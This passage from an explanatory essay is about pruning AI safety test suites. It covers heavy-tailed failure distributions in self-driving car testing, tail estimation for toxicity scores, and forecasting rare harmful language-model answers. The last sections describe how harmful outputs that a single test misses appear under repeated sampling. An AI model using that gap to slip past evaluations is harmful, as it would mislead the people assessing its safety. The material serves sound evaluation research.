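Evaluators can avoid even that by basing severity on what the agent does. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* assigns severity tiers from a fixed list of actions. Changing a setting or writing a draft is in the lowest tier because it's reversible and stays with the user. Sending a message or deleting something is in the middle tier, and making a payment or sending out a password is in the highest. Two evaluators with the same list will always assign the same tier, and neither has to estimate the damage in money or lives.

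In the invented suite, the evaluator would first exempt type 900 from pruning and then divide the other 999 types by frequency. The head would contain 133 types, so the pruned suite would have 134 tests, including the one for type 900. If type 900's severity is 1,000,000, these tests cover 99.8 percent of expected harm and 73 percent of all failures. Dividing by expected harm alone would cover almost as much harm with a single test, but that test would miss nearly every failure that users encounter. With the exemption, type 900's exact severity doesn't affect which tests are kept, because type 900 is excluded from the mean used to divide the others.

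Wrongly exempting a type also does much less damage than wrongly failing to exempt one, so it makes sense to exempt when in doubt. If the evaluator wrongly puts 50 harmless types from the tail into the top class, the suite grows by at most 50 tests. Wrongly exempting a common type can add more than one test, because it lowers the mean for the remaining types. For example, exempting type 1 along with type 900 lengthens the suite from 134 tests to 154. But if the evaluator fails to exempt type 900, the suite loses more than 99 percent of the expected harm it was supposed to cover.

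But rough classes can be wrong too, especially for harms that depend on context. The fixed list of actions puts deletions in the middle tier, whether the agent deletes one old email or a hospital's patient records. An exemption also can't protect a failure type that nobody has thought to put on the list.

The top class can also become too large to be useful. In *MME-Safety*, 31 percent of the samples count as severe. An evaluator who exempted a class of that size would keep almost a third of the suite before dividing anything. To prune more, the evaluator would have to rank the severe harms against each other, which the rough classes don't do.

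## Self-driving cars: when most dangerous situations are never seen in testing

In the invented suite, the evaluator knew exactly how often each failure type occurs. Real evaluators must estimate this from the failures they have seen, and if there are very many rare types, the estimates can be almost worthless. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated the problem with two imaginary fleets of self-driving cars that appear equally safe, although testing improves one far more than the other.

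### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two fleets that each run into an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average. One fleet has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

Suppose the developers drive each fleet for a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Each fleet will have about 1,000 surprises. In the fleet with 100 kinds, each kind comes up about ten times, and the chance that the test misses any of them is less than half a percent. If the developers fix everything they find, that fleet may have no surprises left.

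In the fleet with 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each kind comes up an average of 0.01 times during the test, so the developers see only about 1 percent of them. After they fix those, the other 99 percent still cause 0.99 surprises per million miles, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

More test driving helps very slowly. The developers would need about 69 billion miles to find half the kinds of dangerous situation, and fixing that half would only double the distance between surprises. Seeing every kind at least once would take around 1.2 trillion miles. These figures also depend on every fix working and causing no new problems.

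In the position paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warns that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never reach acceptable safety if surprises on the road follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling.

### A head produced by chance

The test counts of the fleet with 100,000 kinds would look extremely uneven to an evaluator who applied the head/tail rule. About 995 kinds came up at least once, and the other 99,005 never did. The mean count is 0.01, so the head is those 995 kinds, which make up 1 percent of all kinds and account for every surprise in the test.

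But all 100,000 kinds are equally likely, so the 995 kinds in the head are there only by chance. They will cause about 1 percent of future surprises, the same as any other 995 kinds.

In practice, nobody has a list of the kinds of dangerous situation that never came up in testing, so the evaluator would divide only the 995 that did. About 990 of them came up once and about 5 came up more than once. The mean count is just over 1, so the head is those 5 kinds, which account for 1/20,000 of the future risk.

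The 40 percent condition doesn't prevent the mistake, because the heads contain only 1 percent and 0.5 percent of the items. It works better on the fleet with 100 kinds, where the counts cluster around ten and typically 42 to 54 kinds are above the mean, which is too many to allow a division. So the condition tends to rule out a division when the counts are good estimates, and to allow a very uneven one when they are mostly due to chance.

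This problem is separate from the choice between frequency, severity and expected harm. If all surprises are equally harmful, frequency is the right variable, and the true frequencies have no head. But the counts are poor estimates of those frequencies. A kind of surprise that came up once in a billion miles looks 100 times as common as it is, and one that didn't come up looks impossible.

### Whether real roads are like this

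Koopman made up the figure of 100,000 kinds, and the next slide of the talk has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". Later evidence suggests that rare situations matter a lot, but it doesn't show how many kinds there are.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a variant of the power law describes the variation in both human and automated driving, especially in rare behaviour. This supports the idea that driving data are heavy-tailed, although the distribution describes how drivers behave and doesn't count the situations that can go wrong.

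In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng argue that dangerous events are rare and depend on a huge number of variables, such as weather, road layout and other people's behaviour, so most driving data contain very little information about them. They see this, rather than the shape of the distribution, as the essential problem. Koopman's example fits their objection well. The 100,000 kinds all have the same frequency, so their frequencies aren't heavy-tailed in the usual statistical sense. Koopman means that a very large number of rare kinds together make up a large share of the risk, which is enough for the argument.

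In ordinary software, most faults can be ones that very rarely cause a failure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They point out that fixing many such bugs may improve safety less than fixing a few "5-year bugs".

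The argument for relying on frequency is fair, because ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults most likely to cause trouble again, while testers who hunt for exotic situations may spend their time on faults that rarely matter. A real fleet probably has some common faults and a great many rare ones. Counting works for the common faults, but evaluators need a way to tell when they have found all of them.

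### How to tell from an incident log

A quick check is to count the types in the log that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find, divides that count by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the method to software errors, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies it to the situations that a machine-learning system encounters in use.

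The table shows what an evaluator could expect after logging 1,000 failures from each of Koopman's fleets and from the invented suite of 1,000 types.

| Source of the failures | Types that exist | Types seen | Types seen exactly once | Chance that the next failure is a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet with 100 kinds | 100 | 100 | 0 | About 0% |
| Invented suite | 1,000 | 334 | 209 | 21% |
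| Fleet with 100,000 kinds | 100,000 | 995 | 990 | 99% |

The evaluator can calculate the last column without knowing how many types exist. In the invented suite, the most common type appears about 134 times and the tenth most common about 13 times, so the log ranks the common types roughly correctly. The 209 types with one failure each are in no meaningful order, and about a fifth of future failures will be of types that aren't in the log. In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, nearly the whole log is types seen once.

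Another check is to collect a second log and see whether the same kinds are again the most common. If the fleet with 100,000 kinds drove another billion miles, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of encountering any of the 5 kinds in the head again. In the fleet with 100 kinds, nearly all of them would reappear.

An AI developer who builds a safety suite from logged incidents faces the same problem. When most types of incident have occurred once or never, observed frequency is a poor reason to keep one test and drop another, because an incident reported once may be typical of thousands that nobody has reported yet. The developer would do better to decide by severity, or to look for what the incidents have in common.

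### One cause behind many surprises

The best reply to Koopman's argument is that 100,000 kinds of surprise can share causes. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman says in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the system had apparently not been trained in rain or construction zones. A child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest would count as different kinds of surprise, but the same weakness could make the car miss both.

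When many kinds of surprise share a cause, developers can fix kinds they never saw in testing. Suppose the 100,000 kinds come from 100 causes, each responsible for 1,000 kinds. Each kind still comes up once per 100 billion miles, but each cause produces a surprise once per 100 million miles. A billion test miles will reveal each cause about ten times, just as in the fleet with 100 kinds. If the developers fix the causes, they also remove the 99,000 or so unseen kinds.

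The benefit is much smaller if only some kinds share causes. If half of the 100,000 kinds come from 50 shared causes and the rest are unrelated, a billion miles of testing and fixing removes the first half but only 1 percent of the second. The average distance between surprises rises to about 2 million miles, but further progress is again very slow.

Grouping by cause puts types with a shared cause together, whether they are common or rare, and gives each group its own score. By contrast, aggregating the tail merges types only because they are rare.

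It is hard to know whether a group has a single cause. In scenario-based testing, testers divide driving conditions into groups and try examples from each. Zhao and colleagues explain that this saves effort by assuming that failures cluster in certain groups. If they don't, testers can't infer much about the rest of a group from a few examples. Even with a suite that covers every group, testers can't tell how much risk remains unless they also account for how often each situation occurs on the road.

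Broad groups can also make coverage look better than it is. Pal and colleagues note that merging categories can only increase the number of examples in each, so measuring with merged categories gives a lower bound on what the data fail to cover. In a dataset of human movement, they split 14 activities into 78 finer categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity, and a larger share of the situations then had too few examples. In Koopman's example, an evaluator who sorted the 100,000 kinds into 100 groups would soon have examples from every group, and the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 99 percent to almost zero. This drop would be good news if each group had one cause, but meaningless if the groups were just convenient labels.

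Finer groups need more data, though. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to sort motorway situations into catalogues with different numbers of categories. It then calculates how much driving it would take to see every category, including a hypothetical one that hasn't appeared yet, at a chosen level of confidence. The paper describes a trade-off between the quality of the groups and the amount of data needed to fill them.

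Developers can test for a shared cause by fixing the problem using some members of the group, then testing the others, which must be left out of training. If they retrain a car on people in yellow raincoats and it also starts to recognise road workers in yellow vests, the two failures probably had the same cause. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that if developers keep fixing a system until it passes a given set of tests, it is free only of the bugs that those tests can find.

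### Construction zones and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with closed freeway lanes, a problem that is easy to name but hard to fix. Before a June 2026 recall, some cars had driven past signs showing that a ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. None of these caused a collision or an injury.

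California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

One possible explanation is that "construction zone" covers several causes. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which uses dashcam videos to build driving simulations, describes work zones with temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the car's map, and officers who direct traffic with gestures. A car that has learned to read closure signs could still misunderstand an officer's gesture. There may also have been only one cause, and the fix didn't work. The news reports don't give enough detail to tell.

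The other group is stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past buses with their stop signs out. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator is now questioning whether the fix worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place. This is a good reason to keep testing a failure type after somebody has marked it as fixed. It doesn't show that the fix had no effect, because the number of incidents also depends on how many cars were on the road and for how long.

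Waymo is temporarily keeping all 4,488 of its cars off freeways to deal with closed freeway lanes. This also protects against freeway surprises that nobody has seen yet, without anyone having to work out their causes, but passengers lose the freeway trips.

### Preparing for situations nobody has listed

By 2026, Koopman thought developers would probably not solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future, because there are too many rare situations, many of them unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person holding a portable stop sign may be a construction worker who wants the car to stay put, but someone resting a hand on a stop sign's pole may be waiting to cross. Koopman adds that even retraining on a known problem sometimes fails.

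*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also concludes that developers can't list every unusual case in advance, and recommends giving cars the ability to reason from general principles instead of relying on more data. If that works, it would be the most useful kind of shared fix, since one ability would cover many situations. But evaluators would still need unfamiliar cases to test whether a car has that ability.

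Robotaxi companies already rely on remote human assistants when a car's software is uncertain what to do. Koopman argues that this is safe only if the car detects when it needs help and the assistant understands the situation, has the time and controls to resolve it, and seldom makes mistakes. A suite could test whether a car requests help in unfamiliar situations without including every one, but machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident there.

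Better sampling can help when testers know roughly where the failures are. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that the Norwegian assurance company tested on simulations of a drone and of a car with adaptive cruise control. A statistical model first learns which conditions, such as a short following distance at high speed, are likely to lead to failure. The testers then run extra tests under those conditions, along with some ordinary ones, and weight each result to reflect how often its conditions occur in normal operation. This lets them see more failures without overstating how common failures are.

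In both simulations, the method gave more precise estimates than ordinary random testing. DNV acknowledges that the results depend on a realistic simulator and on the testers knowing how often different conditions occur. Liu and Feng add that this type of sampling can become very inefficient in complex traffic. It suits failures that cluster in a region the model can find, but would help much less with 100,000 unrelated ones.

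Safety standards differ on how fully developers can find and deal with dangerous situations before release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares two standards. ISO 21448 presumes that developers can deal with enough of these situations before release to make the remaining risk reasonable. UL 4600 allows for considerable remaining uncertainty, and requires developers to monitor safety indicators and use reports from the road to keep improving the system.

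*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) recommends that developers also investigate near misses and correct their root causes. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so developers can learn from them sooner and with less harm. But a log of near misses can have the same false head as any other log if most types of near miss in it have occurred only once.

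## Toxicity scores that only looked heavy-tailed

The scale on which evaluators score severity can also create a false head, even when they have plenty of data. The head/tail rule is for heavy-tailed data, but evaluators seldom check whether their scores are heavy-tailed. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) checked toxicity scores for text written by language models. The scores looked very heavy-tailed until Zhou put them on a different scale.

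Zhou, who was not studying pruning, wanted to know whether two models with the same average toxicity and equally toxic worst outputs could still differ in how fast extreme scores become rare. The study used four models that anyone can download, with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each continued 30,000 text openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of 100,000 prompts for measuring how readily models produce toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify then scored every continuation between 0 and 1.

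### Measuring the shape of an upper tail

Statisticians describe the shape of an upper tail with a number called the tail index, ξ. If ξ is positive, large values become rare as slowly as in a power law, and there is no maximum. If ξ is zero, large values become rare about as fast as in an exponential distribution, which counts as a light tail. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit.

For a power law, ξ is 1/α, so an α of 2 corresponds to a ξ of 0.5. The mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

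To estimate ξ, Zhou chose a high threshold, such as the 95th percentile, and kept only the scores above it, which are called exceedances. Zhou then fitted a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceeded the threshold. On this curve, the chance that an exceedance is more than y above the threshold is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the typical size of the excess. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential.

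The relation between ξ and α comes from the power law. If values follow a power law, the chance that a value above the threshold u is also above u + y is (1 + y/u)^(−α). This is the formula above with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α.

Other distributions don't match the curve exactly, but for nearly all continuous ones the excesses get closer to it as the threshold rises. Researchers can therefore estimate the chance of events more extreme than any on record. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) compares the method to estimating a "100-year flood" from the heights of smaller floods.

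### A difference that vanished with more prompts

The method uses very little of the data. With 2,000 prompts and a threshold at the 95th percentile, only 100 scores are left to fit.

Zhou ran a pilot of that size on Qwen, with and without random noise added to the numbers that represent the input words inside the model. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with moderate noise. A difference of 0.28 would mean that noise made extreme toxicity much more common relative to ordinary toxicity. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

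The pilot data passed a standard goodness-of-fit test at every noise level, so the test did not reveal a problem. With only 100 points, curves with quite different values of ξ can all fit acceptably. The standard error of the difference between two estimates of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)√(2/n), where n is the number of exceedances in each group. In the pilot this is about 0.25, so chance alone would often produce a difference as large as 0.28.

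The same formula gives the minimum amount of data needed to detect a true difference d:

n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/d².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. If ξ is near zero and d is 0.10, each group needs about 1,570 exceedances, or 31,400 prompts with a threshold at the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many prompts, while detecting a difference of 0.20 takes only 7,860. If ξ is near 0.9, as it seemed to be here, all of these numbers are 3.6 times as large.

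Zhou's own criteria require even more data, because the two confidence intervals must not overlap and the estimated difference must exceed 0.10. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per group, a true difference of 0.15 met both criteria 90 percent of the time. A true difference of 0.10 met them less than half the time, regardless of sample size.

Few safety suites are this large. With one answer each, AIR-Bench's 7,723 items would be slightly too few to detect a difference of 0.20, even if they all measured the same kind of failure.

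### Heavy on one scale, light on another

With 30,000 prompts, sample size was much less of a problem, but the raw scores still gave very high estimates of ξ. The estimate for Mistral-Nemo was 1.21, which corresponds to an α of about 0.83. That implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1.

Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1−s)), which stretches both ends of the scale. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The table shows the estimates before and after the conversion.

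| Model | ξ from raw scores (95th percentile) | ξ from logits (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

The curve failed the test of fit for three of the four models on the raw scale, but passed for all four after the conversion. The different thresholds in the two columns don't explain the change. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile on the raw scale lowered Mistral-Nemo's ξ from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its most toxic outputs scored just below 1.

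Meivar and Avidan had a similar problem with image search, where the similarity between two images can't exceed 1. Depending on the model, 10 to 30 percent of their fits gave a positive ξ, which would allow similarities above 1, so they reset those values to zero.

Zhou attributes the false heavy tails to the upper limit on scores. The bunching near 1 does explain the estimate of −1.01, but the estimates around 1 at the lower threshold probably have a different cause. Most scores are tiny. In the pilot without noise, Qwen's scores averaged about 0.003, and the worst tenth of its outputs averaged only 0.02. A score that small is almost exactly e raised to the power of its logit. Exponentiating a variable with an exponential tail produces a power law, so logits with a light tail of this kind will give scores that look like a power law until they get close to 1.

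This can happen with physical measurements too. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed 33 years of wave heights in the North Sea. The heights gave a ξ of −0.12, which implies a maximum possible height, while their squares gave 0.11, which implies no maximum. Engineers have reason to use either, because the drag force of waves on an offshore structure is proportional to the square of their height. The estimated height of a once-in-a-century sea was 14.7 metres using the heights and 16.3 metres using their squares.

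Wadsworth and colleagues also show that, for a power law, squaring the values doubles ξ, taking square roots halves it, and taking logarithms reduces it to zero. The light tails that Zhou describes as the true ones are therefore only the tails on the logit scale. Zhou claims that the curve fits on this scale, not that the scale is the best one.

### One lucky threshold

Even on the logit scale, Zhou found another result that an evaluator could have mistaken for a discovery. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same average toxicity, both overall and in their worst tenth, but their values of ξ differed by 0.139 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

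No pair passed at any other threshold. Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 as Zhou moved the threshold, so the supposed difference between the models was smaller than the usual variation in Qwen's own estimates. Zhou's protocol rejects an estimate that changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves two percentage points either way, and Qwen's estimate changed by at least that much.

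In the main comparison, at the 99th percentile, these two models were again the only pair with matching averages and matching worst tenths. Their values of ξ differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou concludes that the test detected no difference of at least 0.10 in the only suitable pair, which doesn't rule out such a difference. The evidence is weak even for that conclusion. One percent of 30,000 prompts is 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 the protocol requires. By Zhou's formula, 300 exceedances are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.23 or more. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile after seeing the results.

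Fitting a curve above a threshold can work well when the answer can be checked. Meivar and Avidan used it to predict how accurately five models would search 100 million images, after testing them on 5 million. Their predictions were within about 0.01 of the true accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving the threshold between the 90th and 99th percentiles made little difference. They could check the predictions because they had also run the full search. Evaluators who want to know about failures more extreme than any they've seen have no such results to check against.

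### How the scale decides which tests stay

Changing the scale moves the mean, which matters more for pruning than the exact value of ξ. Suppose a suite has five cases with toxicity scores of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and an evaluator divides them at the mean twice, first using the raw scores and then using their logits.

| Case | Raw score | Above the mean? | Logit | Above the mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
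| A | 0.001 | No | −6.9 | No |
| B | 0.01 | No | −4.6 | No |
| C | 0.1 | No | −2.2 | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | No | −1.4 | Yes |
| E | 0.9 | Yes | 2.2 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.24 | | −2.6 | |

On the raw scale, only case E stays. On the logit scale, C and D stay as well, because the mean logit of −2.6 corresponds to a raw score of only 0.07. The head is then 60 percent of the list, so under the 40 percent condition, the evaluator would not divide the list. The models' behaviour and the order of the scores are the same on both scales.

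Another transform can have the opposite effect. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and combined AI judges' ratings of bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability into a harm score between 0 and 1. The worst answers were bunched near 1, and for most models the worst 5 percent of prompts averaged above 0.96. To spread these scores out, the paper replaced each score H with −log(1−H), which turns 0.9 into 2.3 and 0.999 into 6.9. It describes the resulting distributions as heavy-tailed.

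If five cases had harm scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.999, the mean would be 0.83 and three cases would be above it. After this transform, only the last case would be above the mean. Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are meaningful as a ranking but aren't calibrated to real-world harm, so an evaluator has no good reason to divide the cases at the mean.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem with judges' ratings on scales such as 1 to 10. Treating the steps between ratings as equal can systematically reverse the apparent effects, and collecting more data doesn't help.

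In *A Recursive Definition of Goodness of Space*, Jiang advises mapmakers that they don't need to check beforehand whether data have a long tail, because small heads at two or more divisions show that they do. Following this advice with toxicity scores would make the problem harder to notice, because the small heads may only reflect the scale.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the cases, starting with the worst, avoids this difficulty because none of these transforms changes the ranking. In the table, the worst fifth is case E on either scale.

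An evaluator can also look for a quantity with natural units. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models use excessive computing resources, and measures severity by the length of the response. Averaging lengths makes sense because a 2,000-word response is twice as long as a 1,000-word one. But length doesn't show whether the content is dangerous.

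### Toxicity scores and actual harm

Detoxify scores how likely a text is to be toxic, not how much harm it does. A user asked about this on the project's GitHub page and was told that the scores are probabilities, like those of a similar tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises as an insult could therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

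Three Mistral-Nemo outputs of different severity all scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional character's threat of murder, a football fan's rant and a quarrel between passengers. No transform can recover a difference in severity that the classifier didn't measure.

Zhou also rescored the same outputs by how improbable each one was according to Qwen's predictions, a measure with no upper limit. This time the curve failed the test of fit for every model. The highest scores went to text unlike ordinary prose, such as code fragments and website boilerplate. A general safety suite also mixes different types of failure, and a single curve or mean may not describe any of them well.

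The study covers one benchmark, two ways of scoring and four models that are small by the standards of 2026. Zhou cites earlier work that also found light tails, in the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. None of this is evidence about catastrophic harm. Financial losses are often heavy-tailed, and they can be very large even when a toxicity classifier rates the text that caused them as harmless.

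Harm can be heavy-tailed even when scores are light-tailed, if it rises fast enough with the score. Suppose the logits above some threshold exceed it by an exponentially distributed amount that averages 1 point. If harm doubles with each extra point, it follows a power law with an α of about 1.44. If harm triples with each point, α is about 0.91 and the average harm is infinite. The scores are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use them alone to determine how fast harm rises.

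## Language models whose harmful answers are too rare to appear in a normal test

A toxicity score describes an answer a model has already given. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and harmful instructions on another. If the harmful answer comes up once in 10,000 tries, a suite that runs the prompt once will almost certainly record a pass, and an evaluator who prunes passing prompts will remove this one.

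Researchers have begun to estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer instead. Their results suggest that most prompts that can produce one look safe in an ordinary test. The head/tail rule also works better on these probabilities than on a list of passes and failures, provided the evaluator records how many prompts it removes.

### A probability for each prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If 3 in every 1,000 answers to a prompt contain instructions for making a poison, the prompt's elicitation probability for that behaviour is 0.003.

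Most of the group worked at Anthropic, and their concern was scale. A typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. They describe the risk of a deployment with n prompts in three ways:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. It counts only prompts that produce the behaviour routinely.
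- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every prompt once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The worst-query risk is only 1 in 10,000, and the behaviour frequency is zero at any threshold above that, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent. The head/tail rule can't prune this list because no prompt is above the mean. Pruning by failure probability makes sense only if a few prompts are much riskier than the rest.

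### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

An evaluator with 1,000 prompts probably hasn't tested the sort of prompt that turns up once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad it would be from the way elicitation probabilities rise among the worst prompts in the test:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
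3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the fraction of all tested prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a light upper tail, with a ξ of zero, so that log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. They expect this partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models' errors shrink as training grows. They suggest that future work check which tail shape fits in each case.

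For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1 percent of prompts and the top 0.1 percent. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its remaining value with every further factor of ten.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
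| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 15 |

If all the prompts follow this line, asking each of the 1,000 once would reveal a failure in only about one test in 5,800. With 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 percent. A deployment 100 times as large as the test would have nearly 600 times the risk because it would probably include prompts more likely to produce a harmful answer than any in the test.

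Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. It's a good comparison, partly because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which measurements near the surface wouldn't reveal.

### How accurate the forecasts were

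Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 prompts. They forecast the worst-query risk from at most 1,000 of these, then compared it with the actual risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they forecast the risk of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability directly instead of sampling thousands of answers.

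They compared the line through the ten highest scores with a lognormal fit. This fit assumes that −log p follows a lognormal distribution, so the scores follow a normal distribution. It uses the average and spread of all the scores, so the many low-risk prompts largely determine its forecast for the worst ones.

| Result for the misuse forecasts | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal fit |
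|---|---|---|
| Average log error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average log error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average log error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means that a forecast was off by a factor of ten, so the average errors for the worst-query risk correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. Neither method is precise, but the lognormal's bias is more dangerous because underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

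The line's forecasts varied widely in accuracy. They came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The results were better when Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, with 86 percent of misuse forecasts falling within a factor of ten.

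The method also worked in a smaller test that was closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where failures were rare, and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average log error for the worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the assumption that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst one tested.

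Ten scores are very few, though, so another random set of test prompts could give a different line. Using 100 test prompts instead of 1,000 made the average error, expressed as a factor, about five times as large. Zhou's toxicity estimates were unstable even with far more than ten points, although Zhou was also trying to estimate the shape of the upper tail, which Jones and colleagues assume. Jones and colleagues also never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line twice as far on the logarithmic scale as their longest forecast did.

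### The same request, 10,000 times

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* therefore looks at whole answers. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used them without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from five small, openly available models, and an AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

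For comparison, they also collected a single answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on a single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

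Llama-3.1-8B failed on 5 requests (1.6 percent) in the single try, but about 232 (74 percent) can make it fail. An evaluator who kept only those 5 would have removed about 98 percent of the requests that can make the model fail.

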